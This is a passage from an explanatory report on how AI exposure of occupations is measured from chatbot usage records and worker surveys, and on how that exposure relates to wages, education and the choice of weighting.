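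"Covered" is 1 if a task passes two tests and 0 otherwise. The task must be feasible, meaning that Eloundou and colleagues rated it 0.5 or 1 in 2023, and it must have enough work-related use of Claude. "Type of use" is 1 if people fully automate the task, 0.5 if they only use Claude as an assistant, and in between if use is mixed.

The hypothetical economist from the start of this report had a predicted exposure of 0.65. With some invented figures for Claude use, the same person's observed exposure would be 0.45:

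| Task | Share of week | 2023 rating | Claude use for work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data | 40% | 1 | Enough, half of it automated | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| Writing research reports | 30% | 0.5 | Enough, all of it assisted | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Teaching | 20% | 0.5 | Too little | 0 |
| Testifying | 10% | 0 | Any amount | 0 |

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the usage threshold and the half weight are judgment calls, but report that occupations rank in almost the same order under many alternatives. The scores can still change considerably. With full weight for assisted use, the economist would score 0.70, slightly above the predicted figure.

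Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, largely because companies use the API for their main tasks, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Across computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, compared with predicted exposure of 94%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

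The researchers used the Current Population Survey to compare unexposed workers with the most exposed quarter of workers. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Workers in the exposed group were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women. The comparison leaves out the middle 45% of workers, so it can't show whether pay rises steadily with exposure.

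The survey answers date from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. These occupations already paid more when people began using chatbots for them, so generative AI can't have caused the pay gap.

### The circularity in the feasibility filter

Observed exposure depends partly on ratings made in 2023. If the raters decided that a language model couldn't help with a task, the task counts as zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it. The score can therefore show that people don't use AI for a task the raters called feasible, but it misses any use of AI for tasks they ruled out.

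The 2023 ratings classify authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of people using Claude for it. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can all keep use below what is feasible.

The filter could affect the score even though tasks rated infeasible account for only 3% of Claude use. The score depends on how many tasks pass the threshold, and a small share of use can be spread over many tasks. In a sample of a million conversations, 3% is 30,000, which could in principle be enough for 2,000 tasks if the threshold were as low as the 15 conversations that Handa and colleagues required.

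The filter probably affects low-paid jobs most, because those jobs have the most tasks that raters judged infeasible. Excluding these tasks would make the wage gradient steeper. But there is a good case for the filter, because some of the excluded conversations are likely to be mismatches, such as a home cook's question that Claude matched to a restaurant cook's task. Without published scores that omit the filter, it is hard to tell how much real use it removes.

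The overlap also affects studies that use the score as independent evidence. When an occupation's predicted and observed exposure are both high, part of the agreement comes from both measures using the 2023 ratings. Calibrating newer predictions to Claude data, as Mouchel and colleagues did, brings some of those ratings into the new index. The ratings also describe the AI of early 2023, so the filter excludes tasks that have become feasible since then.

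### Assisted and automated use

The half weight in observed exposure relies on a distinction that Handa and colleagues introduced. Claude classified each conversation into one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Type | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automated | Hands over the whole task with little further input |
| Feedback loop | Automated | Reports back results, such as error messages, until the task works |
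| Task iteration | Assisted | Refines a draft or plan together with Claude |
| Learning | Assisted | Asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Assisted | Asks Claude to check finished work |

"Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?" found that Claude assisted people with tasks in 57% of conversations and automated tasks in 43%. Human reviewers agreed with this classification in 91% of the 150 conversations they checked. The automated share may be too high, because Claude's records don't show whether people edit its answers elsewhere.

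Directive conversations rose from 27% of chats in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, when assisted use was again more common than automated use. In the API data, about three-quarters of use was automated. But each API record contains a single exchange and isn't linked to earlier ones, so the researchers could miss collaboration that runs over several requests. This matters most for office work, which is about twice as common in the API data as in chats. If the API records overstate how automated that work is, they raise the observed exposure of clerical jobs.

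In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) examined how the two types of use relate to pay. They matched Anthropic's public data to 415 occupations in the 2024 Current Population Survey and gave more weight to tasks that workers do often. Their exposure measure is an occupation's share of all Claude conversations, not the share of a job that AI could do. By this measure, postsecondary teachers account for 20% of exposure, partly because the category combines 37 O\*NET occupations.

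They then used a regression to relate exposure to hourly wages, controlling for workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs. A 1% increase in total exposure was associated with 0.5% higher wages. When they separated the two types of exposure, a 1% increase in assisted exposure was associated with 2.5% higher wages, and a 1% increase in automated exposure with 2.3% lower wages.

The two large effects nearly cancel out. If assisted and automated exposure both rise by 1%, the predicted wage rises by only 0.2%. Among occupations with similar total Claude use, those where it leans toward assistance tend to pay more than those where it leans toward automation.

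Average wages are consistent with this. The ten occupations where assisted use most exceeds automated use pay $55 an hour on average, well above the overall mean of $37.62, while the ten that lean most toward automation pay $33, not far below the mean. The two types of exposure are almost equal for most occupations, so the estimates depend heavily on a few exceptions, such as software developers and postsecondary teachers.

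The size of the effects is also hard to believe, so their signs are more useful than their magnitudes. If the estimates are taken literally, an occupation with twice the assisted exposure of another and the same automated exposure would pay more than five times as much.

If well-paid jobs do lean toward assisted use, counting that use at half weight reduces the wage gradient of observed exposure. Suppose Claude covers 40% of the working time in each of two jobs. The job where people automate all of that work scores 0.40, and the job where they only use Claude as an assistant scores 0.20. The half weight suits a measure of the risk that AI replaces workers, but it understates how much people in assisted jobs use AI.

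### Why the link with wages does not show an effect on pay

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns write that automated exposure "reduces wages", but their data can't show this because they compared different occupations at one point in time. To find out whether AI changed an occupation's pay, researchers would need to know what that occupation would have paid without AI.

Several other explanations fit the same correlation. Pay could influence use, since well-paid workers are more likely to sit at a computer all day and to have an employer who buys the software. The type of work could also influence both pay and use. Designing a system or planning a course takes judgment, which employers pay for and which leads people to go back and forth with a chatbot. Filling in a standard form is easier to hand over to a chatbot, and jobs with many such tasks paid less long before chatbots existed. The controls for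 job content can account for some of these differences but probably not all.

The timing also makes a causal explanation unlikely. Wages in 2024 mostly reflect decades of training, bargaining and demand, and Massenkoff and McCrory found that a large pay gap already existed before ChatGPT.

A stronger design follows the same occupations over time. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo that uses Anthropic's usage data. This comparison could give a different answer from the positive correlation, because an occupation can pay more than others while its pay grows more slowly. But the design depends on the assumption that exposed and unexposed occupations would have had similar wage growth without AI, and the period includes the pandemic.

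### Who uses Claude

Claude's users differ from the American workforce in ways that affect the wage curve. For the latest edition of its Economic Index, the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude records. About 30% of these users worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of the workforce, and only 12% were women. The sample left out people with fewer than five sessions in the study period, so it describes regular users better than occasional ones.

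Differences between US states also suggest that the peak in the upper quarter of wages may reflect programmers' pay more than a general tendency for people at that pay level to use AI. In the January edition, the share of workers in computing jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person across states, while income was a less clear predictor.

The drop at the top of the wage scale may partly come from the matching method. Managers made up 23% of the survey respondents, about three times their share of the workforce, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Much of managers' use therefore probably counts toward other occupations, as in the Microsoft 365 data. A curve based on users' actual jobs could stay higher among well-paid managers, but it might not for surgeons and anesthesiologists, whose work is largely physical.

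Newer users have brought different work to Claude. In the March edition, which covers one week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) estimated each task's value from the average hourly wage of the workers who normally do it. The average for Claude chats had fallen from $49.30 to $47.90. According to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job*, the average wage across the economy was $37.30, so the typical task still came from better-paid work. The Claude figures are estimates of what such work usually pays, although the article describes them as users' own wages.

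The decline happened mainly because people asked more simple questions about topics such as sports and the weather, and because programmers moved some of their work from chats to the API, where the average task value rose. The wage gradient in chats can therefore flatten without programmers using Claude any less. Personal use also rose from 35% to 42% of chats between November and February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays.

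Long-standing users bring Claude more demanding work. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work than newer users. The schooling needed to understand a user's request rose by almost a year for each additional year since signing up. Learning may explain some of this, but early users may also have been more technical from the start, and those who got little out of Claude had probably stopped using it. Early adopters made up more of the user base when the 2024 data behind the original peak were collected.

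Counting conversations also hides differences in how much text each one involves. For the June edition, Anthropic measured the text that Claude processed and generated in work conversations. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text as those from the lowest-paid third, partly because well-paid work more often produces long outputs such as apps. However, the link between wages and text use is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as much text.

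The June survey also asked people how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, but consistently exceeded that exposure. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupations, and because few workers do every task O\*NET lists for their job. Both explanations show the limits of applying one score to everyone in an occupation.

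## Evidence from surveys of workers

Anthropic's June survey reached only Claude users. Other surveys include workers who use no AI. Where researchers have split the answers by pay or schooling, better-paid and better-educated workers use generative AI far more than others. The most detailed survey, by Bick and colleagues, also gives an adoption rate for each occupation. The better predictions of exposure rank occupations fairly well by adoption rate, but clerical workers use AI much less than either the predictions or chatbot records suggest.

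### Four waves of one survey

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Respondents belong to an online panel and earn a small payment for each survey they complete. The researchers weighted the answers to match official figures on age, sex, schooling, income, employment and broad occupation.

Respondents typed in their job title and picked the closest match from a list of suggestions. The researchers dropped the workers who found no match, about 4%. They then defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% of workers said yes, up from 33% in August 2024.

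Respondents did an average of 4.7 of the ten work activities that the survey listed for their occupation. The share who use AI varies widely between activities. For example, 61% of those who read documents to gather technical information use AI for it, but none of those who drive vehicles to or at work sites use it for driving.

An online panel could overstate AI use, since its members are comfortable with computers. But the team's earlier estimates of ChatGPT use were close to those from a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses, including some without internet access. Respondents may not notice AI built into other software, so the researchers treat their estimates of AI use as a lower bound.

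Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow." In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but a majority does in only about 40%. No activity has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of activities exceed 50%. In the occupations with the most users, nearly everyone uses AI for something, but different workers use it for different parts of the job.

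### The occupations with the most and least use

| Highest adoption | Share of workers | Lowest adoption | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | Animal caretakers | 5% |
| Information security analysts | 85% | Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82% | Licensed practical nurses | 10% |
| Computer programmers | 81% | Painters and paperhangers | 10% |
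| Public relations specialists | 80% | General maintenance and repair workers | 11% |
| Personal financial advisors | 80% | Fast food and counter workers | 11% |
| Chief executives | 80% | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11% |
| Software developers | 79% | Other installation and repair workers | 13% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 79% | Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
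| Computer and information systems managers | 78% | Stockers and order fillers | 15% |

The ten occupations on the left usually require at least a bachelor's degree and pay more than the national median. Most of those on the right require a high school diploma or less and pay below the median. Licensed practical nurses are the clearest exception, because they complete a training program after high school and earn more than the typical worker.

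Within the top ten, use doesn't keep rising with pay. Public relations specialists earn about half as much as software developers but are just as likely to use AI. Chief executives, the best paid of the ten, have the same adoption rate as financial advisors. Their rate is still hard to reconcile with the low use among the best-paid occupations in Claude's records, and it supports the suspicion that matching conversations to tasks misses much of managers' use.

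Bick and colleagues do not report how adoption correlates with wages or education requirements. Twenty occupations from the two extremes can't show whether use rises steadily between them.

### How well predictions rank occupations by adoption

The researchers compared adoption with six predicted scores, using occupations with at least 20 respondents and giving more weight to larger ones:

| Predicted score | Correlation with adoption | Share of differences between occupations |
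|---|---|---|
| Felten index of abilities | 0.73 | 53% |
| Zeta (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.70 | 50% |
| Beta (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.63 | 40% |
| AI patents (Webb) | 0.48 | 23% |
| Alpha (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.21 | 5% |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.08 | Under 1% |

Zeta may do better than alpha because it accounts for extra software, and chatbots have since gained some of that software, such as web search and file reading. Alpha may also do badly because Bick and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings, which agreed poorly with the 2023 human ratings on alpha.

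The two best scores tend to rise with pay, so adoption probably does too. But the scores' correlations with adoption are about 0.7, so adoption could rise much less steeply with pay than the scores do. Lindenlaub and colleagues also found that exposure predicted adoption only moderately well in a survey of German workers.

Small samples explain part of the gap between predictions and adoption. If the true rate in an occupation is 50%, an estimate from a sample of 20 people will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even so, occupation rates from one wave correlated at around 0.8 with those from another. With four waves combined, chance should account for only a small part of the gap, at least in larger occupations.

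Predictions do much worse for individuals. A worker's occupation accounts for 17.6% of the differences between workers in whether they use AI, and the best predicted scores account for less than 9%. Occupation can account for a small share even when occupations differ widely, because each can contain many users and many non-users. For example, if half of all workers were in an occupation where 20% use AI and half were in one where 70% do, occupation would account for only about a quarter of the differences between workers.

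### Clerical jobs and other misses

Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line between adoption and zeta to find the occupations whose adoption was furthest from the predicted rate. An occupation's predicted adoption is the line's value at its zeta score, which is the typical adoption rate among occupations with the same exposure.

| Occupation | Actual adoption | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|
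| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Operations research analysts | 33.0% | 61.0% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
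| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 73.2% | 34.2% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

The clerical misses are the most convincing because they all go in the same direction and involve several related jobs. The surprising rates in manual work warrant more caution. The largest misses tend to be in occupations with few respondents, where chance has the most influence. Equipment operators in an online survey panel may also be more at ease with technology than their colleagues. Painters, who work in the same industry, have an adoption rate of 10%.

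These misses probably make adoption rise more steeply with wages than zeta does. Clerical jobs are numerous and mostly pay below the average. If people in them use AI much less than predicted, use is lower than predicted in the lower half of the pay scale, while chief executives and security analysts raise it near the top. Some misses, such as those for laundry workers and operations research analysts, have the opposite effect, but these occupations are smaller.

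AI use may vary more among the best-paid jobs than the figure for chief executives suggests. Of the people who evaluate patients' conditions or treatments, 4% use AI for that task, and 5% of those who prescribe treatments or medical devices use AI to do so. Doctors do both and are among the highest-paid workers in the country. They could still have a high adoption rate if they use AI for other tasks, such as paperwork, but only about 15% of people who prepare health or medical documents use AI for them.

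Adoption rates and chat records can differ without either being wrong, as they do for customer service representatives. Tomlinson and colleagues gave these workers one of the highest Copilot scores and listed responding to customer inquiries among the activities that contribute most to the highest-scoring occupations. In the survey, 30% of representatives use AI, compared with 45% of all workers in May 2026. A customer who asks Copilot about a faulty phone raises the representatives' score even if no representative has ever used Copilot.

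Automation could widen the difference further. If a company has Claude answer customers' emails, the observed exposure of customer service representatives rises, but its representatives can truthfully say that they don't use AI. Adoption rates may therefore miss some of the work that AI does instead of people. If companies automate mostly clerical work, adoption rates make low-paid jobs look less affected than they are.

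### The cost of adopting AI

Bick and colleagues explain the gaps with a simple model in which a worker uses AI for an activity when the gain is larger than the cost of adopting it:

gain in productivity > barrier for the activity + barrier for the worker + other barriers

The barrier for the activity is the same for everyone who does it and includes privacy rules, legal liability and the need to connect AI to company records. The barrier for the worker applies to everything that person does and reflects skills, beliefs and experience with AI. The third barrier covers individual quirks, such as finding AI easier to use for coding than for brainstorming. An activity's adoption rate is the share of people for whom the gain from AI is larger than the sum of the three barriers.

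Suppose AI would double the speed at which a public relations specialist and a medical secretary write letters, a gain of 100%. The specialist faces barriers equivalent to 20% for the activity and 30% personally. The total, 50%, is less than the gain, so the specialist uses AI. The secretary has the same personal barrier, but patient records raise the barrier for the activity to 90%. The total, 120%, is more than the gain, so the secretary writes the letters without AI. A rating rule based on time saved would give both activities the same score.

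Exposure can therefore mispredict adoption because an activity has high barriers to using AI, because the people who do it face high barriers, or because the raters misjudged the gain. The largest errors among activities fit the first explanation. Predicted adoption is 28% both for checking documents for accuracy or compliance and for researching laws and precedents, but 8% of people who check documents use AI to do so, compared with 50% of people who research laws and precedents.

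The explanation is limited because nobody has measured the barriers. Bick and colleagues infer them from the same gaps the barriers are meant to explain. For instance, they suggest that clerical workers have fewer technical skills or weaker incentives, and that workers who use AI more than predicted have more freedom in how they work.

In its 2025 household survey, the Federal Reserve (2026) found that 30% of employees who often or always control how they complete tasks had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 20% of those with less control. Control over tasks explains only a little of why use rises with schooling. About 62% of employees with at least a bachelor's degree often or always have such control, compared with 48% of those with no more than a high school education. These differences would produce a gap in use of one to two points between the two education groups,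 but the actual gap is more than 20 points.

Employers also create barriers to using AI. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics blog post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 37% of employed respondents said their workplace offers no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibits them.

Some barriers to using AI may fall with practice. Bick and colleagues found that people who already used AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more activities than newer users in comparable jobs. Because early users may have been keener from the start, the researchers also measured how often other people use AI for the rest of each worker's activities, which the worker's own enthusiasm does not affect. Workers whose other activities suit AI were more likely to use it for any given activity. A 10-point increase in AI use for the other activities was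 associated with a 5- to 7-point increase in use for the given activity.

This result depends on the assumption that AI enthusiasts do not choose jobs with many activities that suit AI. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimated increase fell to about one point and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If learning does matter, some of today's gaps between occupations reflect which workers started using AI first, and those gaps could narrow as others gain experience.

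### A worker's schooling and the job's requirement

Bick and colleagues also compared people who do the same activity, which helps to separate workers' schooling from the work they do. The activity accounts for 11.2% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's education, age, race and sex raises this only to 12.7%. Accounting instead for each worker raises it to 44%, because some people use AI for much of their work and others for none.

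Workers' own schooling therefore seems to matter little among people doing the same activity. But a small share of the variation can still amount to a noticeable difference in use. With an average adoption rate of about 20% per activity, an extra 1.5% of variation would correspond to demographic groups typically being about five percentage points above or below the average for the same activity. The researchers do not say how much of this comes from schooling alone, and they do not test the job's education requirement directly. Comparing people who do the same activity removes much, but not all, of what separates degree-level jobs from others.

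Before any such adjustment, the differences by schooling are large. The Federal Reserve asked workers whether they had used generative AI for their job in the past month and whether their employer encourages it:

| Worker's own schooling | Used AI for work | Employer encourages AI |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 10% | 8% |
| Some college or technical degree | 17% | 12% |
| Associate degree | 20% | 14% |
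| Bachelor's degree | 34% | 27% |
| Graduate degree | 43% | 31% |

Predicted exposure falls in Job Zone 5, but AI use doesn't fall among people with graduate degrees. Both can be true because many people with graduate degrees work in jobs that don't require one. Physicians and scientists may also use AI for a small part of their work, even if their jobs have low predicted exposure overall.

The New York Fed's November 2025 survey found a similar divide, with 58.7% of college graduates and 22.9% of other workers having used AI in their job during the past year. On these figures, having a degree would by itself account for about 13% of the differences in AI use between workers, not far below the 17.6% that Bick and colleagues found for detailed occupation. If schooling adds little among people who do the same activities, most of this gap probably comes from the jobs graduates hold.

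The education gap in AI use may also be growing. Pew Research Center (2025) found that workers with at least a bachelor's degree accounted for most of the past year's increase in AI use. The share of these workers who do at least some of their work with AI rose from 20% to 28% (The Spokesman-Review, 2025), while the share of all workers rose from 16% to 21%.

### Use by workers' own pay

Liberty Street Economics also reported that AI use rose with income, from 15.9% among workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3% among those earning over $200,000. These bands group individuals by income, so a highly paid sales manager and a highly paid surgeon fall into the same one. If better-paid workers within an occupation use AI more, use can rise more steeply with individual income than with an occupation's average wage.

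Daily use is even more uneven. The Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reported on a poll of 4,000 workers in the United States and Britain in early 2026, in which more than 60% of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Focaldata, the polling company, put daily use among all workers at less than one in five. If at least 16% of workers outside the best-paid group used AI daily, that group contains fewer than one worker in ten.

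British workers use AI somewhat less than Americans. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job in early 2026. The British figure from the same research was around 36%, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office. In a different survey in mid-2024, about a quarter of British workers said they used AI-enabled software of some kind, according to Henseke and colleagues.

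Much of this use is light. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 60% of those who used AI for their job said they did "very little" of their work with it. The most common tools were Copilot (58% of users) and ChatGPT (48%), so records of Claude use are a narrow basis for conclusions about British workers.

Reported AI use depends on what the survey asks, so it is risky to compare a pay or education group in one survey with a group in another. The New York Fed counted any use in the past year and found a rate of 39%. The Federal Reserve counted only use in the past month, told respondents to ignore AI results in search engines, and found a rate of 25%.

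Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 people in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark between November 2023 and January 2024. They linked the answers to official records, which let them compare what ChatGPT users and non-users had earned before ChatGPT came out. Users had earned slightly more, despite having spent less time in their jobs. Use was highest among software developers, at 79%, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

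The pay gap was small in that study, perhaps because it covered only exposed white-collar occupations. It left out cleaners, drivers and cooks, whose low pay and low use of AI account for much of the link between pay and AI use in surveys of all workers.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard also followed Danish workers over time, comparing changes in earnings and hours between those who adopted AI chatbots and those who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2%. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused the large pay gaps between users and non-users in other surveys. Some adopters did move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. Too few moved to affect average earnings, but such moves can strengthen the link between an occupation's pay and its AI use even if AI doesn't raise pay in any job.

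### Why chat records and the survey disagree

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with public data on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot use. For each source, they calculated the share of AI use in each of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, and between Claude and Copilot it was only 0.08.

| Source | Most common activity | Its share of use | Share of ten most common | Correlation with survey |
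|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 22% | – |
| ChatGPT | Editing written materials | 15.1% | 53% | 0.11 |
| Claude | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 46% | 0.34 |
| Copilot | Gathering information | 23.2% | 61% | 0.10 |

Some disagreement is unavoidable because the records count chats and the survey counts people. The number of chats about an activity is proportional to how common the activity is, what share of people use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose report writing makes up 10% of all work and translation 1%, and a quarter of report writers and half of translators use AI. If each use takes the same number of chats, reports would produce five times as many chats as translation, even though translators are twice as likely to use AI.

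Bick and colleagues adjusted for how common each activity is and still found little agreement. Their main explanation is that classifiers file chats under generic activities because they usually have the text but not the user's occupation. An economics professor who asks for help with data for a study is, in O\*NET's terms, researching a topic in their area of expertise. A classifier may instead label this "analyze data," an activity that O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

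Editing, which also stood out in the Microsoft 365 data, makes up more than 15% of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. A single activity also accounts for between half and two-thirds of the squared disagreement between the survey and each set of chat records.

The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement for the same reason. Rank correlations, which limit the influence of a few very large values, were 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and each set of records, and 0.62 to 0.69 between the sets of records. The sources agree moderately on which activities are common in AI use and much less on how common they are. Grouping activities into 37 broader categories raises the ordinary correlation with the survey to 0.54 for both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 for Copilot.

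The survey may misrecord what workers use AI for, because respondents choose from ten activities that O\*NET rates as important for their occupation. A manager who mostly uses AI to polish emails, for example, may have no better option than "direct organizational operations." Chat logs are therefore a better guide to what AI does for workers, though the survey better shows who uses it.

Tomlinson and colleagues matched chats to general activities because they want to estimate where AI could be useful. They argue that matching chats to job-specific tasks makes it harder to see abilities that apply across occupations. The user's occupation matters little for that estimate.

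Their 0.05% threshold also limits the effect of overfull categories, because editing counts the same toward coverage whether it has 2% of conversations or 15%. The criticism applies more strongly to measures based on an occupation's share of conversations, such as the one Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns used to relate Claude use to wages.

Even with a threshold, Copilot scores can miss AI use in activities that receive almost no chats. One example is directing an organization's operations. O\*NET links this activity to occupations that employ 43% of workers, and about a third of the people who do it use AI for it. Yet its share of user goals in the Copilot data rounds to 0.0%, below the threshold. The Copilot score for user goals therefore does not count AI use in an important part of managers' work. Since many managers are well paid, this is one reason to suspect that the weak link between Copilot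 scores and wages understates how much AI use rises with pay.

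## How weighting and comparison groups change the answer

The same exposure scores can show that AI exposure rises strongly with pay, weakly or not at all. The result depends on how much weight researchers give each occupation, which occupations they compare and how finely they group them.

### One set of scores, three correlations

Suppose an economy has five occupations, with invented wages and scores. The last two columns give two possible workforces of 12 million people:

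| Occupation | Wage ($ thousands) | Score | Workforce A (millions) | Workforce B (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 30 | 0.05 | 2 | 6 |
| Clerks | 40 | 0.35 | 6 | 2 |
| Electricians | 60 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysts | 90 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Managers | 120 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

If every occupation counts equally, the average wage is $68,000 and the average score is 0.21. The correlation measures whether occupations above one average also tend to be above the other. The first step is to multiply each occupation's distance from the average wage by its distance from the average score:

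| Occupation | Distance from average wage | Distance from average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | −38 | −0.16 | 6.08 |
| Clerks | −28 | 0.14 | −3.92 |
| Electricians | −8 | −0.11 | 0.88 |
| Analysts | 22 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Managers | 52 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

The products add up to 7.10. To put this on a scale from −1 to 1, square the distances in each column and add them up, which gives 5,480 for wages and 0.067 for scores. Then divide:

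*r* = 7.10 ÷ √(5,480 × 0.067) = 7.10 ÷ 19.16 = 0.37

Employment weighting follows the same steps but counts each occupation once per worker in both the averages and the sums. In workforce A, the average wage falls to $52,500 and the average score rises to about 0.25. Cleaners now contribute 8.8 to the total, but clerks contribute −7.8, which cancels most of it. The total is 1.1 and the divisor is 38.8, so *r* is 0.03. In workforce B, the total is 20.0 and the divisor is 40.6, so *r* is 0.49.

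Each occupation has the same wage and exposure score in both workforces. The only difference is that half of the workers in A are clerks, who have low pay and a high score, while half of those in B are cleaners, who have low pay and a low score.

### Weighting in the Copilot study

The weak correlation that Tomlinson and colleagues emphasize weights occupations by employment. They also calculated it with every occupation counted equally:

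| Copilot score | Counted equally | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version, user goals | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2025 version, AI actions | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2025 version, both | – | 0.07 |
| October 2026 version, user goals | 0.17 | – |
| October 2026 version, AI actions | 0.32 | – |
| October 2026 version, both | – | 0.13 |

The difference comes mainly from the large, low-paid sales and office occupations, which affect the Copilot result in the same way that the clerks affect the result in workforce A.

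The unweighted figures also help explain why the headline correlation rose between the two versions. The figure for user goals stayed at 0.17, while the one for AI actions rose from 0.21 to 0.32. The later version discounts physical tasks, which affects the measure of AI actions but not the measure of user goals, so this change probably accounts for more of the rise than the new wage data.

Tomlinson and colleagues give two reasons for weighting occupations by employment. First, their question is about the workforce, so an occupation with more workers should matter more. Second, the boundaries between occupations are partly arbitrary. The official list has separate entries for short-order, restaurant, cafeteria and fast-food cooks, but a single entry for the 836,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners. An unweighted correlation therefore treats these cooks as four occupations and the cleaners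 as one.

Occupations also differ in size. The 2025 data include 2.86 million customer service representatives and 570 prosthodontists, so weighting by employment makes the first occupation count about 5,000 times as much as the second. Eleven of the 40 highest-scoring occupations, including historians, mathematicians and geographers, have fewer than 10,000 workers each and about 52,000 in total. Without weights, these eleven count as much as any other eleven occupations.

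The weighted correlation addresses the better question, but it depends heavily on the scores of a few large occupations. If the clerks in workforce A scored 0.20 instead of 0.35, the weighted correlation would be 0.53 instead of 0.03. In the real data, these large occupations include sales and office jobs, where Copilot scores conflict most with Gemini records and worker surveys.

Weighting also affects how scores vary with education. In the 2025 version, average scores rise in fairly regular steps from one education level to the next only when every occupation counts equally. With weights, large clerical and sales occupations raise the average for jobs that need no degree. Counting occupations equally probably also inflates the averages for the top education levels, because O\*NET lists many kinds of college teacher as separate occupations. Teachers of business (0.37), economics (0.35) and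 library science (0.34) are all among the 40 highest scorers.

### Weighting predictions has the opposite effect

Tomlinson and colleagues note that most earlier studies did not weight by employment, and suggest that this may partly explain why those studies found a stronger link with wages. Figures in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) show that it can't be the main reason. Across 767 occupations and 130.6 million workers, the correlation between pay and the exposure that Eloundou and colleagues predicted in 2023 is 0.417 when every occupation counts equally, and rises to 0.485 when occupations are weighted by employment.

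Weighting lowers the correlation for Copilot and raises it for the predictions. With the 2025 Copilot scores, the gap between the two correlations is about 0.2 without weights and 0.4 with them. With the later Copilot score, the weighted gap is still about 0.35.

This happens because the predictions give low scores to the largest group of low-paid workers. Frank and colleagues sorted occupations into ten groups by wage. The lowest-paid group employs 30.3 million people, or 23% of the total, and has the lowest average exposure, at 0.18. Weighting gives these workers more influence, as it does for the cleaners in workforce B. Copilot scores follow this pattern less closely, since food service workers score above managers.

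The comparison is not exact because Frank and colleagues used the logarithm of 2021 wages, which counts every doubling of pay equally and so reduces the influence of very high earners. In the invented example, though, taking logarithms only raises the unweighted correlation from 0.37 to 0.40.

The correlation also depends on which people are compared. Frank and colleagues also calculated it for only the 321 occupations that recent graduates in their sample had entered. It was 0.376 when each occupation counted equally and 0.486 when they weighted each occupation by the number of graduates who entered it. Across individual graduates, the correlation between the exposure of their first job and its estimated salary was 0.339. Salaries vary within an occupation but exposure scores don't, which usually weakens the correlation for individuals.

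Switching to another predicted exposure score can matter more than changing the weighting or comparison group. In their research review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) correlated several exposure measures with the logarithm of median wages. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for AI measures and were negative for some older automation measures.

### Weights inside a usage score

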